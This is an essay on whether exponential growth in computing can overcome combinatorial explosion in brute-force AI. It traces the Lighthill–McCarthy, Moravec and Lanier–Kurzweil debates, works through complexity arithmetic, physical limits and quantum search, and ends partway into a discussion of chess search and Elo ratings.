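# Whether exponential growth in computing power can overcome the scaling problems of brute-force AI

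## The claim that problems outgrow computers, and the first replies

Brute force, in artificial intelligence (AI), means getting a result by trying or computing very many possibilities, with little built-in knowledge of the problem. It needs fast machines, and computers have become faster throughout their history. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated that the amount of computation a given sum could buy rose a millionfold between 1940 and 1980. Whether such growth can enable brute-force methods to solve the hard problems of AI has been disputed since the early 1970s. Doubters argue that problems grow too, and that the computation they require often grows faster than computing power does.

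Speech recognition shows why the question is hard to settle. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1972), a survey of the field for a British funding body, the Cambridge mathematician Sir James Lighthill judged that a program that learned to recognise words from many different speakers seemed feasible only for a vocabulary about as small as the ten decimal digits. Twenty years later Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated Sphinx II, which, by Moravec's account, could handle any English speaker and several thousand words. According to the inventor Ray Kurzweil in *One Half of an Argument* (2001), an ordinary customer could by then buy a package with a 100,000-word vocabulary for $50, whereas in 1985 $5,000 had bought one with 1,000 words that could not follow continuous speech and needed three hours of training before use.

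So the limit did not hold, but it is less clear whether that was because of faster computers or better methods. Working that out takes a few definitions and some arithmetic.

### Definitions, and what they imply for speech

A combinatorial explosion is the rapid growth in the number of possible combinations as a problem gets larger. For example, a ten-word vocabulary allows 10⁵ (100,000) five-word utterances, while a 100,000-word vocabulary allows 10²⁵. A brute-force speech recogniser that compared a recording with every possible utterance would have to do 10²⁰ times as much work for the larger vocabulary.

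Compute is the amount of computation a program uses. Today it is usually measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single arithmetic step on a decimal number. FLOP/s is the number of these a machine performs per second. Earlier writers mostly used millions of instructions per second (MIPS).

A quantity that grows exponentially doubles over a fixed period, called its doubling time. Ten doublings multiply it by about a thousand, twenty by about a million and thirty by about a billion. Moravec estimated that computer capacity doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months by the late 1990s. At those rates, capacity doubled roughly twenty times between 1972 and 2001.

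People often call all of this Moore's law, but Moore's law is narrower. Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on an integrated circuit (a chip) was doubling at regular intervals, now usually given as about two years. This is a trend in one industry's products, not a law of physics. Speed and price have tended to improve along with the number of components, but they are different quantities, and so is the total compute used in a calculation. A laboratory can get ten times the compute by buying ten times as many chips, even if the chips themselves don't improve.

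In speech recognition, machines became about a million times better over the period, while the brute-force job became 10²⁰ times larger, a shortfall of 10¹⁴. Faster computers cannot have made the brute-force recogniser practical, and programmers instead found a way to do without it. The word detectors in Sphinx II were statistical tables, and an automatic learning procedure set the entries from hundreds of hours of recordings of thousands of volunteers. This method still needed a lot of computing power. Sphinx II ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with a further 100 MIPS of special signal-processing circuits, at a time when most AI researchers had only just moved beyond 1 MIPS. Sphinx II probably needed both the learning method and the faster hardware to work.

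### Lighthill's version of the claim

The Science Research Council, which funded British university research, was receiving more and more applications for AI work and wanted an opinion from outside the field. Lighthill, who worked on fluid mechanics, spent two months reading and talking to researchers, and finished his survey in July 1972. The Council published it in April 1973, with comments by several specialists, in *Artificial intelligence* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

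Lighthill, a mathematician, singled out one general cause of the field's disappointments, the failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion. His clearest example was automatic theorem proving. Given unlimited time, a program can prove any statement that follows from a set of axioms in first-order logic by generating all possible proofs, shortest first, until it reaches the right one. This brute-force method raised high hopes in the 1950s and early 1960s. By 1972, Lighthill reported, the people most involved were stressing that the explosion was "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power".

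Lighthill applied the same reasoning to the most admired AI program of the day, Terry Winograd's system at MIT, which could converse in English about coloured blocks on a table-top. A large computer and very sophisticated programming were barely enough for slow conversation about that small world, and he expected the combinatorial explosion to hinder any extension to a much wider one.

In a less often quoted part of his argument, Lighthill said that the programs that did work relied on heuristics, which are rules of thumb that let a program skip most of the possibilities but don't guarantee the best answer. He saw heuristics as human knowledge that a programmer had put into the machine. A successful chess program was therefore not really an example of machine intelligence, in his view, because its intelligence came from the people who had devised its method of scoring positions, while the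 computer contributed speed and reliability.

Lighthill relied on what specialists had told him and gave no measurements, such as running times for a theorem prover on successive machines or an estimate of how fast the work grew. His predictions also have a mixed record. He thought machine recognition of handwriting looked completely out of reach, but by 1998 Moravec could point to the Post Office using it to sort mail. Lighthill also reported a general view, which proved correct, that nobody in the twentieth century would build a highly general system able to learn or organise itself over a large body of knowledge.

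The survey damaged the field in Britain. A retrospective page, *Lighthill 1973 Report*, describes a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) discusses the episode alongside the current argument over whether AI is a technological leap or a financial bubble.

### McCarthy's answer

John McCarthy, who led AI research at Stanford, and other scientists debated Lighthill at the Royal Institution in June 1973 for a BBC television programme. AIAI's *Lighthill Controversy Debate at the Royal Institution* (2017) preserves the programme. McCarthy then complained in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill treated the combinatorial explosion as a recent discovery that had spoiled everyone's plans. He wrote that AI researchers had recognised it from the beginning, and that "heuristic" normally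 means a device for reducing it. Lighthill called any use of stored knowledge a heuristic, which McCarthy argued missed the research problem altogether, because nobody yet knew how to represent knowledge of the world in a program.

McCarthy used chess as an example of what researchers had learned about search from experiment. The first writers of chess programs had assumed, like Lighthill, that the skill lay in scoring positions, but experience showed that choosing which moves to examine mattered more. McCarthy wrote in his notes for the debate, *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), that the programs lose because they look at the wrong variations.

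This is a good answer to the charge that AI researchers had been naive about the explosion, but a weaker one to the charge that they had no way around it. McCarthy admitted that some people had briefly been over-optimistic about what general-purpose heuristics could do in theorem proving, and he rated the field's success so far as only moderate. Both men thought that unguided search would fail on any interesting problem, however fast the computer, but they disagreed about whether the science of finding ways to guide it had prospects.

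### Lanier's laptop and Kurzweil's reply

By the end of the century computers were thousands of times faster, and some writers had begun to expect this growth to produce machine intelligence more or less by itself. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier attacked that idea in *One Half a Manifesto*, an essay published on the website Edge in 2000. He argued that researchers had made a fetish of Moore's law and forgotten that the problems processors have to solve scale as impressively as the processors do.

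His example for non-technical readers was a program that indexed the files on his laptop so he could search them by content. Ten years earlier, the indexing had taken about an hour. His new laptop was far faster and had more capacity, but he had to leave the program running overnight.

If computing speed doubles every 18 months, it rises roughly a hundredfold in ten years. If "overnight" means eight hours, the job took eight times as long on a machine a hundred times as fast, so it must have involved some 800 times as much work. Much of that increase would come from having more files, since the progress that sped up the processor also enlarged the disk. Lanier blamed three other things too. With most of the essential algorithms, doubling the size of a job much more than doubles its running time, and some algorithms are worse than others. The parts of a computer improve at different rates,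 and his disk had grown faster than the speed of the connection to it, creating a bottleneck. And large programs accumulate old code, which programmers under pressure to keep up with the next generation of hardware never have time to clean up.

Lanier's claim resembles Lighthill's but rests on a different mechanism. Lighthill meant problems where each added fact multiplies the possibilities. The work of indexing files grows much more slowly than that, and Lanier's laptop fell behind because users gave it ever larger jobs. The story is weak evidence, since it relies on two running times recalled by one man, though anybody who has watched a new computer slow down will find it plausible.

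Kurzweil replied the following year. Lanier had also complained that computers had become slower to respond to a keypress, and Kurzweil attributed this to users' demands. He argued that growing speed and memory would soon remove the delays if users were willing to freeze what their software did, but they keep asking for more, so software always runs at the edge of what is feasible. He invited Lanier to try doing some real work on a fifteen-year-old personal computer. By the same reasoning, the indexing program's old hour-long job would take 36 seconds on a machine a hundred times as fast, if the files stayed the same.

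Exponential growth in computing does overwhelm a task that stays the same size, but this argument cannot establish that the tasks AI researchers care about stay the same size.

Kurzweil also argued that the growth would continue. He said that every computing technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly, then very fast, then levelling off as engineers exhaust its potential. Overall progress stays exponential, in his view, because a new technology takes over when the old one levels off. He counted five such technologies in the twentieth century: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the fifth. He expected flat chips to reach their limits within ten to fifteen years and three-dimensional circuits to replace them.

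Four successful moves from one computing technology to the next are a respectable record, but they don't establish a mechanism that would produce another. Kurzweil's explanation was that the pressure to find a successor rises as the limits of the old technology come into view. It no doubt does, but that pressure doesn't guarantee that a successor exists or that it will arrive before the old technology stops improving.

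On a different point he conceded more to Lanier than the tone of the exchange suggests. He agreed that adequate hardware was necessary but not sufficient for human-level AI. He planned to get the software by copying the brain's methods as neuroscientists worked them out, which he thought would take about thirty years. He also estimated, from his experience of running software teams, that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, while the price-performance of processors (the computation per second that a fixed sum buys) doubled every year. Over thirty years, productivity would grow by a factor of 32 and price-performance by a factor of a billion. Even on an optimist's figures, then, hardware would improve far faster than people's ability to write programs for it by hand.

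### A quarrel inside AI, 1976

A quarter of a century earlier, a student in McCarthy's own laboratory had argued that the main thing wrong with AI was a lack of computing power. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, Moravec (1976) claimed that there were "known brute force solutions to most AI problems" but that existing machines were too weak to run them. As a result, he argued, researchers were spending their careers looking for methods that needed less computation, even where they had no evidence that such methods existed. He compared this to designing the perfect aeroplane from first principles with a feeble engine, when with enough power anything will fly and engineers can refine the wings afterwards.

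Moravec made two estimates of how weak the machines were. For the first, he assumed that the human visual system applies about a thousand simple operations, such as picking out edges, to each image of a million points, and handles ten images a second. That is 10,000 whole-image operations per second. The PDP-10, the standard computer of AI laboratories, needed 160 seconds for one. The shortfall was 10,000 times 160, or 1.6 million, which he cut by a factor of ten because a program need not apply every operation to every part of a picture. The second estimate compared the rate at which 40 billion neurons could change state with the rate at which a PDP-10 could, and gave a gap of about a million, the figure he adopted.

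He thought the gap could close in about ten years. His chart of transistor prices since 1950 showed the cost of an electronic function falling tenfold every five years, or a hundredfold in a decade. He needed a thousandfold drop, because he wanted a million small computers of roughly PDP-10 class for a million dollars, which in 1976 would buy about a thousand. He got the remaining factor of ten by predicting that microprocessors would make prices drop a hundredfold, rather than tenfold, in the first five years. At the steady rate on his chart, the gap would have taken fifteen years to close.

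McCarthy replied in *Comments on "The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence" by Hans Moravec*, which survives in a file dated 29 May 1976. He called the statement about known brute-force solutions "simply false". He wrote that the current ideas in AI were not guaranteed to produce human-level intelligence or vision even with a billion times the present processing power, a thousand times what Moravec was asking for. He also believed that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if programmed well enough. But he allowed that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's millionfold increase.

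He calculated that, if Moravec was right, a PDP-10 could do everything the visual system does to one picture in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. A newer model could do it in 32,000 seconds, or about nine hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. He concluded that if a brute-force solution to vision was really known, Moravec ought to be able to demonstrate it, slowly, on one picture.

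The objection is strong, because a working method still gives the right answer eventually, even on a slow machine. Moravec could have pointed to the machine's small memory, but a better defence already in his essay is that more power would let researchers compare rival schemes by experiment and improve them. One 44-hour run is feasible, but testing a thousand variants to find out which works would take five years. On this view, computing power matters most for discovering methods, which is reasonable but means giving up the claim that the methods were already known.

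### How Moravec's view moved

Moravec went on revising his forecast for decades, and Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, set out the successive versions with some candour.

| When he made the forecast | Operations per second for human-level AI | Kind of machine | Expected arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1970s | 10¹² | A million linked microprocessors, for a few billion dollars | About ten years later |
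| End of the 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer, with an effort like that of the weapons laboratories | About twenty years later |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1990s | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

The date slipped by more than forty years, but he had also changed what he was forecasting. The requirement rose a hundredfold, and the budget fell about three-millionfold, from a few billion dollars to a thousand. Together, these changes are a factor of some 300 million, or 28 doublings in 46 years. That is one doubling every 20 months or so, close to the pace he had charted. His growth curve was not far off, but he had misjudged how much anyone would pay for a researcher's computer. The computers that AI laboratories used stayed at about 1 MIPS until around 1990, because the falling price of computing led to cheaper machines instead of more powerful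 ones.

The million-dollar version in the 1976 essay did fail on its own terms. In 2004 Virginia Tech joined 1,100 Macintosh computers into a machine that performed over 10¹³ operations per second for about $6 million, so 10¹² operations per second for a million dollars was within reach by then, as much as 18 years late. Human-level AI had not arrived, though by then Moravec thought it required 10¹⁴.

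By 1998, Moravec had also changed his view of what computing power was for, writing less about known brute-force solutions and more about learning. In his experience of robot vision, the best programs at 1 MIPS were carefully hand-crafted and could track a white line. Programs at 100 MIPS could follow a road, and they had so many adjustable settings that a learning procedure set them better than a programmer could. He concluded that AI improved at about the same pace as the hardware available to researchers.

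The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, objected to Moravec's choice of examples. He argued that many AI researchers had avoided vision, speech, handwriting and chess because these fields seemed to depend on computing speed. Those researchers had chosen problems that seemed to be limited by a lack of knowledge, and Hanson saw no particular reason for progress on those to follow processor speed. Moravec answered that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs enormous amounts of both computation and knowledge. When pressed, he granted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers were given vast computing power overnight, but he still considered computer power the main limit on progress under current conditions.

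McCarthy did not change his view. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, a question-and-answer article for general readers, McCarthy (2007) repeated that the computers of thirty years before had been fast enough, if only people had known how to program them. Chess machines had by then beaten the world champion, but this did not impress him, because they substituted large amounts of computation for understanding. He thought that whenever a program needed a lot of computation to match a person, its designers had failed to understand the task. That may be true, but it means almost no evidence could count against his position, since any brute-force success would be treated as another sign of ignorance.

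### Three questions in one dispute

These people were often answering different questions. One is whether there is any method that would work given more compute. McCarthy pressed Moravec on this question about vision, and Hanson raised a version of it twenty years later. Researchers cannot answer it directly with faster hardware, although faster hardware can make their search for a method much quicker. In theorem proving, nobody doubted that a method existed, because logic guarantees one.

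The trouble there was how fast the required computation grows with the size of the problem, which differs enormously between the examples. Moravec's vision estimate involves no combinatorial explosion, because the program applies a fixed list of operations to every point of the image, and twice as many points mean twice the work. Twenty doublings of computing power would therefore close the millionfold gap he calculated. Theorem proving by exhaustive search has no such fixed gap, since harder theorems need longer proofs and the number of candidate proofs multiplies with every step. Lighthill could therefore be entirely right about theorem provers and Moravec right about the computing that vision needed.

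How long compute can keep growing is a separate question, and the only one of the three that Kurzweil's S-curves address. It matters a great deal when the gap is fixed and the method is known. It matters less than one might expect for the brute-force speech recogniser, which would still have been short by a factor of 10¹⁴ after all the progress between 1972 and 2001. Closing that gap would take about 47 more doublings, which is nearly half a century at the one-year pace Kurzweil saw in 2001 and more than ninety years at the older pace of one every two years.

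## What a growing computer buys against different kinds of problem

A faster computer can solve a larger problem in the same time. How much larger depends on how quickly the work grows with problem size, and can be calculated with simple algebra for each kind of growth.

The size of the problem, n, might be the number of files to index, cities to visit or moves to look ahead. If the available compute doubles every d years, then after t years the researcher has 2^(t/d) times as much as at the start. The largest problem the researcher can then solve is the one that takes 2^(t/d) times as much work as the largest they could solve at the start.

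### Work that grows as a power of n

A program that compares each of n files with every other file makes about n² comparisons. Computer scientists call work polynomial when it is proportional to a fixed power of n, written nᵏ. If computing power doubles every d years, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in t years. The problem size n can then grow by the kth root of that factor, 2^(t/(kd)), so it doubles every kd years. With compute doubling every two years, the file-comparing program can handle twice as many files every four years, and a method with k = 5 can handle a problem twice as large every ten.

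So the problem size also grows exponentially, though more slowly than the computer improves. The power still makes a large practical difference. *Bridging the Band Gap* (Tye, Hofmann and Stanley-Marbell, 2021) compares two ways of sorting a million numbers. Bubble sort, whose work grows as n², takes 10,000 seconds on a machine that does a hundred million operations per second. Merge sort's work grows as n log n, only slightly faster than n. The paper calculates that merge sort takes 6 seconds on a machine a hundred times slower, though base-2 logarithms, which fit merge sort better, give about 20 seconds. Using the 20-second figure, bubble sort does 50,000 times as many operations, and hardware that doubled in speed every two years would need 31 years to become that much faster.

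### Work that multiplies at every step

Brute-force search usually behaves differently. If each step offers b choices, then n steps offer bⁿ combinations, and a program that tries them all does work proportional to bⁿ. Taking logarithms gives the largest solvable size after t years:

n = n₀ + t / (d log₂ b)

Here n₀ is the size solvable at the start, and log₂ b is the number of doublings in a factor of b. In this case, the solvable size grows by a fixed amount each year, 1/(d log₂ b).

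In *Computers and Intractability* (1979), Michael Garey and David Johnson of Bell Laboratories calculated how the largest problem solvable in an hour would change on a computer 1,000 times faster. Many textbooks have imitated their comparison. The middle column below gives their figures, except in the last row. That row and the right-hand column follow from the formulas above.

| Work | On a computer 1,000 times faster, n becomes | With compute doubling every two years, n |
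|---|---|---|
| n | 1,000 times larger | doubles every 2 years |
| n² | 31.6 times larger | doubles every 4 years |
| n³ | 10 times larger | doubles every 6 years |
| n⁵ | 3.98 times larger | doubles every 10 years |
| 2ⁿ | larger by 9.97 | rises by 1 every 2 years |
| 3ⁿ | larger by 6.29 | rises by 1 every 3.2 years |
| 35ⁿ | larger by 1.94 | rises by 1 every 10.3 years |

The last row describes a search with 35 choices per step, roughly the usual estimate for chess. Looking five steps ahead means examining about 53 million sequences, and looking six steps ahead means examining 35 times as many. A factor of 35 is 5.13 doublings, so each further step takes about ten years if compute doubles every two years. If a laboratory also buys more machines and its compute grows fivefold a year, each further step takes about 2.2 years. At either pace, search depth grows only linearly. Going from ten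 steps to twenty would take 103 years at the slower pace and 22 at the faster one.

The textbook *Algorithms* (Dasgupta, Papadimitriou and Vazirani, 2006) gives an example of the same arithmetic. Each Fibonacci number is the sum of the two before it, and the obvious program computes each one by first computing those two from scratch. The program therefore takes about 1.6 times as long for each successive number. Computer speed, doubling every 18 months, also rises about 1.6-fold a year, so a person who can compute the 100th Fibonacci number this year will be able to compute the 101st next year. With this program, the 200th would have taken the fastest computer of the day at least 2⁹² seconds. A program that stores each number as it goes needs only 199 additions for the 200th, so the same task can take exponential or polynomial work, depending on the method.

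Nobody has found such an escape for other tasks. One such task is satisfiability, which means choosing true or false for each of n variables to make a given logical formula true. *NP-complete problems*, a later chapter by the same three writers, estimates that a 2ⁿ method could handle 25 variables in an hour in 1975, 31 in 1985, 38 in 1995 and about 45 when the chapter was written. Had that pace continued, the number would be about 58 today. A method whose work was proportional to n would have handled a problem about 100 times larger each decade. The chapter concludes that Moore's law makes good algorithms more valuable, because a program needs one to solve much larger problems with the extra speed.

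Some exponential methods scale better than others. A table in the University of Washington's *CSE 417 Introduction to Algorithms* shows the largest problem a program can solve in 10¹² steps, which is n = 40 if the work grows as 2ⁿ and n = 400 if it grows as 2^(n/10). Doubling the computer's speed adds 1 to n in the first case and 10 in the second. Lowering the base of the exponential therefore lets a programmer solve larger problems immediately and gain more each year as computers get faster, though the yearly gain is still a fixed amount.

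These formulas describe the hardest inputs of each size, and typical inputs can be much easier.

### Steeper growth, and problems that no speed can solve

The work in some searches grows faster than exponentially. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest tour through n cities. Trying every order takes work proportional to n!, the product of all whole numbers up to n, so each additional city multiplies the work by a larger number than the last one did. If compute doubles every two years, going from 20 cities to 21 in the same running time takes about 8.8 years of growth, and going from 100 to 101 takes about 13.3.

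A slide in Princeton University's *NP-Completeness* describes a brute-force search for the shortest route through 1,000 cities, with every electron in the universe working as a supercomputer for the universe's whole lifetime. On the slide's generous figures, the electrons would execute 10¹¹³ instructions, which is far too few. If checking each ordering of the cities takes one instruction, that is enough for 76 cities. On the same assumption, an ordinary supercomputer that does 10¹⁸ operations per second can handle 22 cities in an hour.

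A huge number of possibilities doesn't always mean a huge amount of work, though. Suppose a business wants to connect its offices by the cheapest set of phone lines. *Computational Complexity for Physicists* (Mertens, 2002) notes that with 100 offices there are more possible networks than atoms in the observable universe. Yet a program that repeatedly adds the cheapest line from the network to an unconnected office always finds the best network, and it can handle thousands of offices in seconds. Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for the travelling salesman problem.

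Doubly exponential work, 2^(2ⁿ), grows even faster, because adding one to n squares the work. An example is a learning program that considers every possible rule for giving a yes-or-no answer from n yes-or-no facts. Five facts allow about 4.3 billion rules, and six allow about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Going from five facts to six takes 32 doublings of computing power, or 64 years at one doubling every two years, and going from six to seven takes another 128 years. The wait doubles with each added fact, so progress nearly stops even if computing power keeps growing exponentially.

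A faster computer doesn't bring a general solution to undecidable problems any closer. Garey and Johnson cite Alan Turing's 1936 result that no algorithm can always determine whether an arbitrary program will eventually stop on a given input. This obstacle is logical and would remain even if every step took no time. A faster computer can run programs for more steps and identify more of those that stop, but if a program is still running after a trillion steps, the user may still not know whether it will stop at the next one.

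### When the problem grows too

So far the researcher has been free to choose the size of the problem. Often other people determine it, for example by saving more files or designing larger chips. Suppose input size grows by r doublings a year and compute by g. For a polynomial algorithm of degree k, the work then grows by kr doublings a year, so running time changes by kr − g doublings a year and increases whenever kr is greater than g.

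Lanier's laptop needed a whole night for an indexing job that had once taken an hour. He gave no growth rates, so this example assumes that his data doubled every year, computer speed doubled every 18 months, and the work was proportional to the data. Then k and r are both 1, g is two-thirds, and running time grows by a third of a doubling each year. After ten years it has increased by a factor of 2^(10/3), or about ten, so the one-hour job takes about ten hours.

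Those assumed rates can explain the overnight run without a combinatorial explosion or inefficient code, but they don't show that this is what happened. If the work had grown with the square of the data, files that doubled only every 25 months would also have turned the one-hour job into an eight-hour one. Two running times aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. The result is also sensitive to k. With data doubling yearly and k = 2, the job would have taken some 10,300 hours, or about 14 months.

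Computer design faces the same difficulty. Dasgupta and his co-authors remarked that many uses of satisfiability come from designing computers, where the instances that need solving grow by much more than one variable every year and a half. Even a polynomial method can fall behind. If the number of components on a chip and the available compute both double every two years, a checking program whose work is proportional to the number of components takes the same time for each generation of chips, but one whose work grows as the square of that number takes twice as long with each generation.

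When work grows exponentially with input size, growth in compute can keep running time from rising only if the input grows very slowly. If n rises by a fixed amount a each year, running time increases whenever a log₂ b is greater than g. In the 35-choice search, with compute doubling every two years, running time increases if users ask for more than one extra step per decade. If n doubles, compute growth can't realistically keep up. Going from 30 yes-or-no variables to 60 multiplies the work by a billion, and going from 60 to 120 multiplies it by a billion billion.

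### Bremermann's limit

The discussion so far assumes that computing power can keep doubling forever. Hans-Joachim Bremermann, a mathematician at Berkeley, thought that physics limits this growth. In *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination* (1962), he conjectured that no system, living or artificial, can process more than 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second for each gram of its mass. He counted a bit as processed when it was sent through a channel inside the machine, for example from the memory to the arithmetic unit.

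A machine must represent information physically, and he supposed that it does so with energy levels. A machine of mass m can use at most its total energy, mc², where c is the speed of light. By Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, a measurement lasting a time Δt cannot distinguish energy levels closer together than about h/Δt, where h is Planck's constant. The machine can register the most bits by dividing its energy among as many markers as possible, each just large enough to register one bit. This allows at most mc²Δt/h bits in the time Δt, or mc²/h bits per second. For one gram, the limit is about 1.4 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second, which he rounded up.

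Bremermann called this a generous estimate, since some of the mass has to serve as measuring apparatus and reliable computing needs redundancy. He then imagined a computer with the mass of the Earth, about 6 × 10²⁷ grams, running for the age of the Earth, which he took to be at most 10¹⁰ years. It could process just under 4 × 10⁹² bits, and he gave 10⁹³ as the bound.

Some modest-looking problems exceed this limit. At one bit per case, searching every setting of 309 yes-or-no variables would exceed it, as would searching every black-and-white pattern on a grid of 18 by 18 squares. A search with 35 choices per step passes the limit after 60 steps. The brute-force speech recogniser with 100,000 words would exceed it on any utterance of nineteen words. Bremermann's own examples included the possible move sequences in chess, which he put at about 10¹²⁰, and the 10³⁰⁰⁰ patterns on a 100-by-100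 mosaic. He also listed a problem with 300 yes-or-no variables as impossible. Its 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases fall just under his total, but that leaves fewer than 500 bits of processing for each case.

The exact ceiling hardly affects these conclusions. An energy limit, for example, would be far stricter. Tye and colleagues give the minimum energy for erasing one bit at room temperature as 2.8 × 10⁻²¹ joules, a bound due to the physicist Rolf Landauer. Converting the Earth's entire mass into energy would provide enough for about 2 × 10⁶² erasures, although a machine that never erased anything could in principle avoid this limit. At one erasure per case, the largest exhaustive search would have 206 variables instead of 308. Lowering the ceiling by a factor of 5 × 10³⁰ removes only about a hundred variables, for the same reason that raising it adds so few.

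Bremermann concluded in 1962 that, for problems in principle, "present day computers are about as fast as they ever will be". This still holds for exhaustive searches as large as the one in his mosaic example. But he applied the idea too widely when he suggested that speed would not resolve the difficulties of pattern recognition. There may be 10³⁰⁰⁰ possible mosaics, but a recogniser processes one at a time, and a method like the one in Moravec's vision estimate would have to process only the 10,000 cells in that mosaic.

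*Transcomputational Problems*, a blog post about the limit, notes that testing whether a number is prime by trying every possible divisor soon becomes hopeless, but much better methods make the limit irrelevant to that task. Better methods help less with another problem the post describes. Larry Stockmeyer proved that any circuit able to decide every formula in a certain class of logical formulas, each short enough to fit into 640 characters, must have more gates than there are atoms in the observable universe. Even so, a small program might solve every formula of this kind that anybody ever managed to write down.

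### What quantum search would change

Bremermann's examples assume ordinary search. A quantum computer can operate on a combination of many possibilities at once, but reading out the result gives only one of them, so the machine needs a way to make the right one likely to appear. Mertens described the hope that quantum computers would make intractable problems tractable. The best support for this hope was Peter Shor's fast quantum method for factoring whole numbers, though Mertens thought in 2002 that a real breakthrough was still missing. Shor's method exploits a repeating pattern in the arithmetic, which a general search does not have.

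Lov Grover published the standard quantum method for searching without any structure to exploit in 1996. It finds the right answer among N possibilities in roughly √N operations, and mathematicians have proved that no quantum method can do substantially better. A search n steps deep with b choices per step has bⁿ possibilities, so Grover's method needs about b^(n/2) operations, which still grows exponentially with n. With 35 choices per step, it takes about as much work as an ordinary search with six. If computing power doubles every two years, searching one step deeper takes about five years of growth instead of ten.

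The saving is enormous for large N. A problem with 300 yes-or-no variables would take around 10⁴⁵ steps instead of 10⁹⁰. Even at 10¹⁸ steps per second, a wildly optimistic speed for a quantum machine, that would take more than a billion times the age of the universe. Slower steps also increase the problem size needed for the quantum method to be worthwhile. If each quantum step took a million times as long as an ordinary step, a single quantum computer would be faster than a single ordinary one only for N above 10¹².

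The doubled yearly gain also depends on quantum computers becoming faster. If engineers build more of them instead, each machine searches its own share of the possibilities, and a hundred machines finish only ten times sooner than one. In a fixed time, twice as many machines can search only twice as many possibilities. Quantum search then gives a single large increase in n, after which n rises at the same yearly rate as with ordinary computers.

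### How near a fixed target has to be

A researcher who can now solve an exponential problem of size n₀ must wait (n₁ − n₀) × d × log₂ b years to solve one of size n₁.

According to *Transcomputational Problems*, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak wrote what he describes as his first program to move a knight around a chessboard so that it visited every square once. The program tried every possible move, and before running it he realised that it would take about 10²⁵ years. The problem stays the same size because a chessboard never grows, but computers would still have to double in speed 83 times to finish the job in one year. At one doubling every two years, that would take 166 years.

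Exponential growth in compute outpaces work that scales as nᵏ, as long as the input size n grows at less than 1/k times the rate of compute. If the work grows exponentially with n, the largest n that can be solved rises by a constant amount each year, which is enough only if the target is fixed and can be reached in the doublings that hardware has left. Bremermann's limit gives a rough upper bound on the remaining doublings. An Earth-sized computer at the limit would process about 10⁷⁵ bits per second, about 190 doublings beyond a machine that does 10¹⁸ operations per second, if each operation counts as one bit.

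Growth in computing power has brought some problems of fixed size within reach. In 1979 Garey and Johnson calculated that a 2ⁿ method at a million steps per second would need 366 centuries for a problem of size 60. A supercomputer that does 10¹⁸ steps per second could finish it in just over a second, if its processors could share the work perfectly. For a problem of size 100, the same supercomputer would need about 400 centuries.

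## Chess, Go and weather forecasts: measured returns to more computation

If computing power doubles at regular intervals, a brute-force search can look a fixed number of steps further ahead each year. The value of this gain depends on how much each extra step improves the result. Games are useful for measuring that improvement because people have rated the play of chess programs since the 1950s. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) uses records from chess, Go and three practical fields to measure the effect of additional computing power.

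### How a chess program looks ahead

A brute-force chess program starts from the current position and generates every legal move, then every reply to each of those moves, and so on to a chosen depth. A ply is one move by one player. The branching factor is the average number of legal moves in a position, which is about 35 in chess.

Few of these lines of play reach the end of a game, so the program gives the last position in each line a score that estimates who is winning, for example by adding up the values of the remaining pieces. It then works backwards to the current position. Where White is to move, it keeps the highest of the scores that follow, and where Black is to move, it keeps the lowest, since Black will choose whatever is worst for White. The program then plays the move with the best score.

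Much of this work is unnecessary. Suppose White is choosing between moves A and B. After A, Black has two replies, which score +3 and +1 for White. Black would choose the second, so A is worth +1. The program then turns to B, and the first reply it tries scores −2. B is therefore worth at most −2, which is worse than A, so the program can skip Black's other replies to B.

This shortcut is called alpha-beta pruning. McCarthy recommended it in 1956 to Alex Bernstein, who was writing a chess program at IBM and was unconvinced. The pruned search chooses a move as good as the one the full search would choose. How much work it saves depends on the order the program tries the moves. If the program tries the worst moves first, pruning may save nothing. If it tries the best move first every time, one strong reply is enough to reject each inferior move, so the program considers all the legal moves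 only at every other ply. A search d plies deep with branching factor b then examines roughly b^(d/2) positions instead of b^d, as Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) explain in *Checkers Is Solved*.

At best, alpha-beta pruning cuts the effective branching factor of chess from 35 to its square root, about 5.9. Searching one ply deeper then takes 2.6 doublings of computing power instead of 5.1. Grover's quantum method offers the same reduction, but alpha-beta runs on an ordinary computer.

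Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions per second. In three minutes it could examine 36 billion, enough to look nearly seven plies ahead without pruning or nearly fourteen with perfect pruning. Even with pruning, each further ply multiplied the work.

### What a rating point means

Chess players measure strength with a system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo. Only differences between ratings matter. A player rated D points above an opponent should score on average

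1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

points per game, where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. Equal players expect 0.5 each. An advantage of 200 points gives an expected score of 0.76, and an advantage of 400 gives 0.91. Beginners rate around 800, and the highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, in May 2014.

### Sixty years of results

Thompson and colleagues collected chess data from Bernstein's program of 1957 through Komodo 13.1, which competed in the 2019 World Computer Chess Championship. The ratings come from games against people up to 2006 and from games between programs after that, because the programs had become too strong for people to test. For each field, the researchers fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power, so the slope is the gain in performance from a tenfold increase in computing power.

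| Field | Data points | Change with ten times the computing power | Variation the line accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
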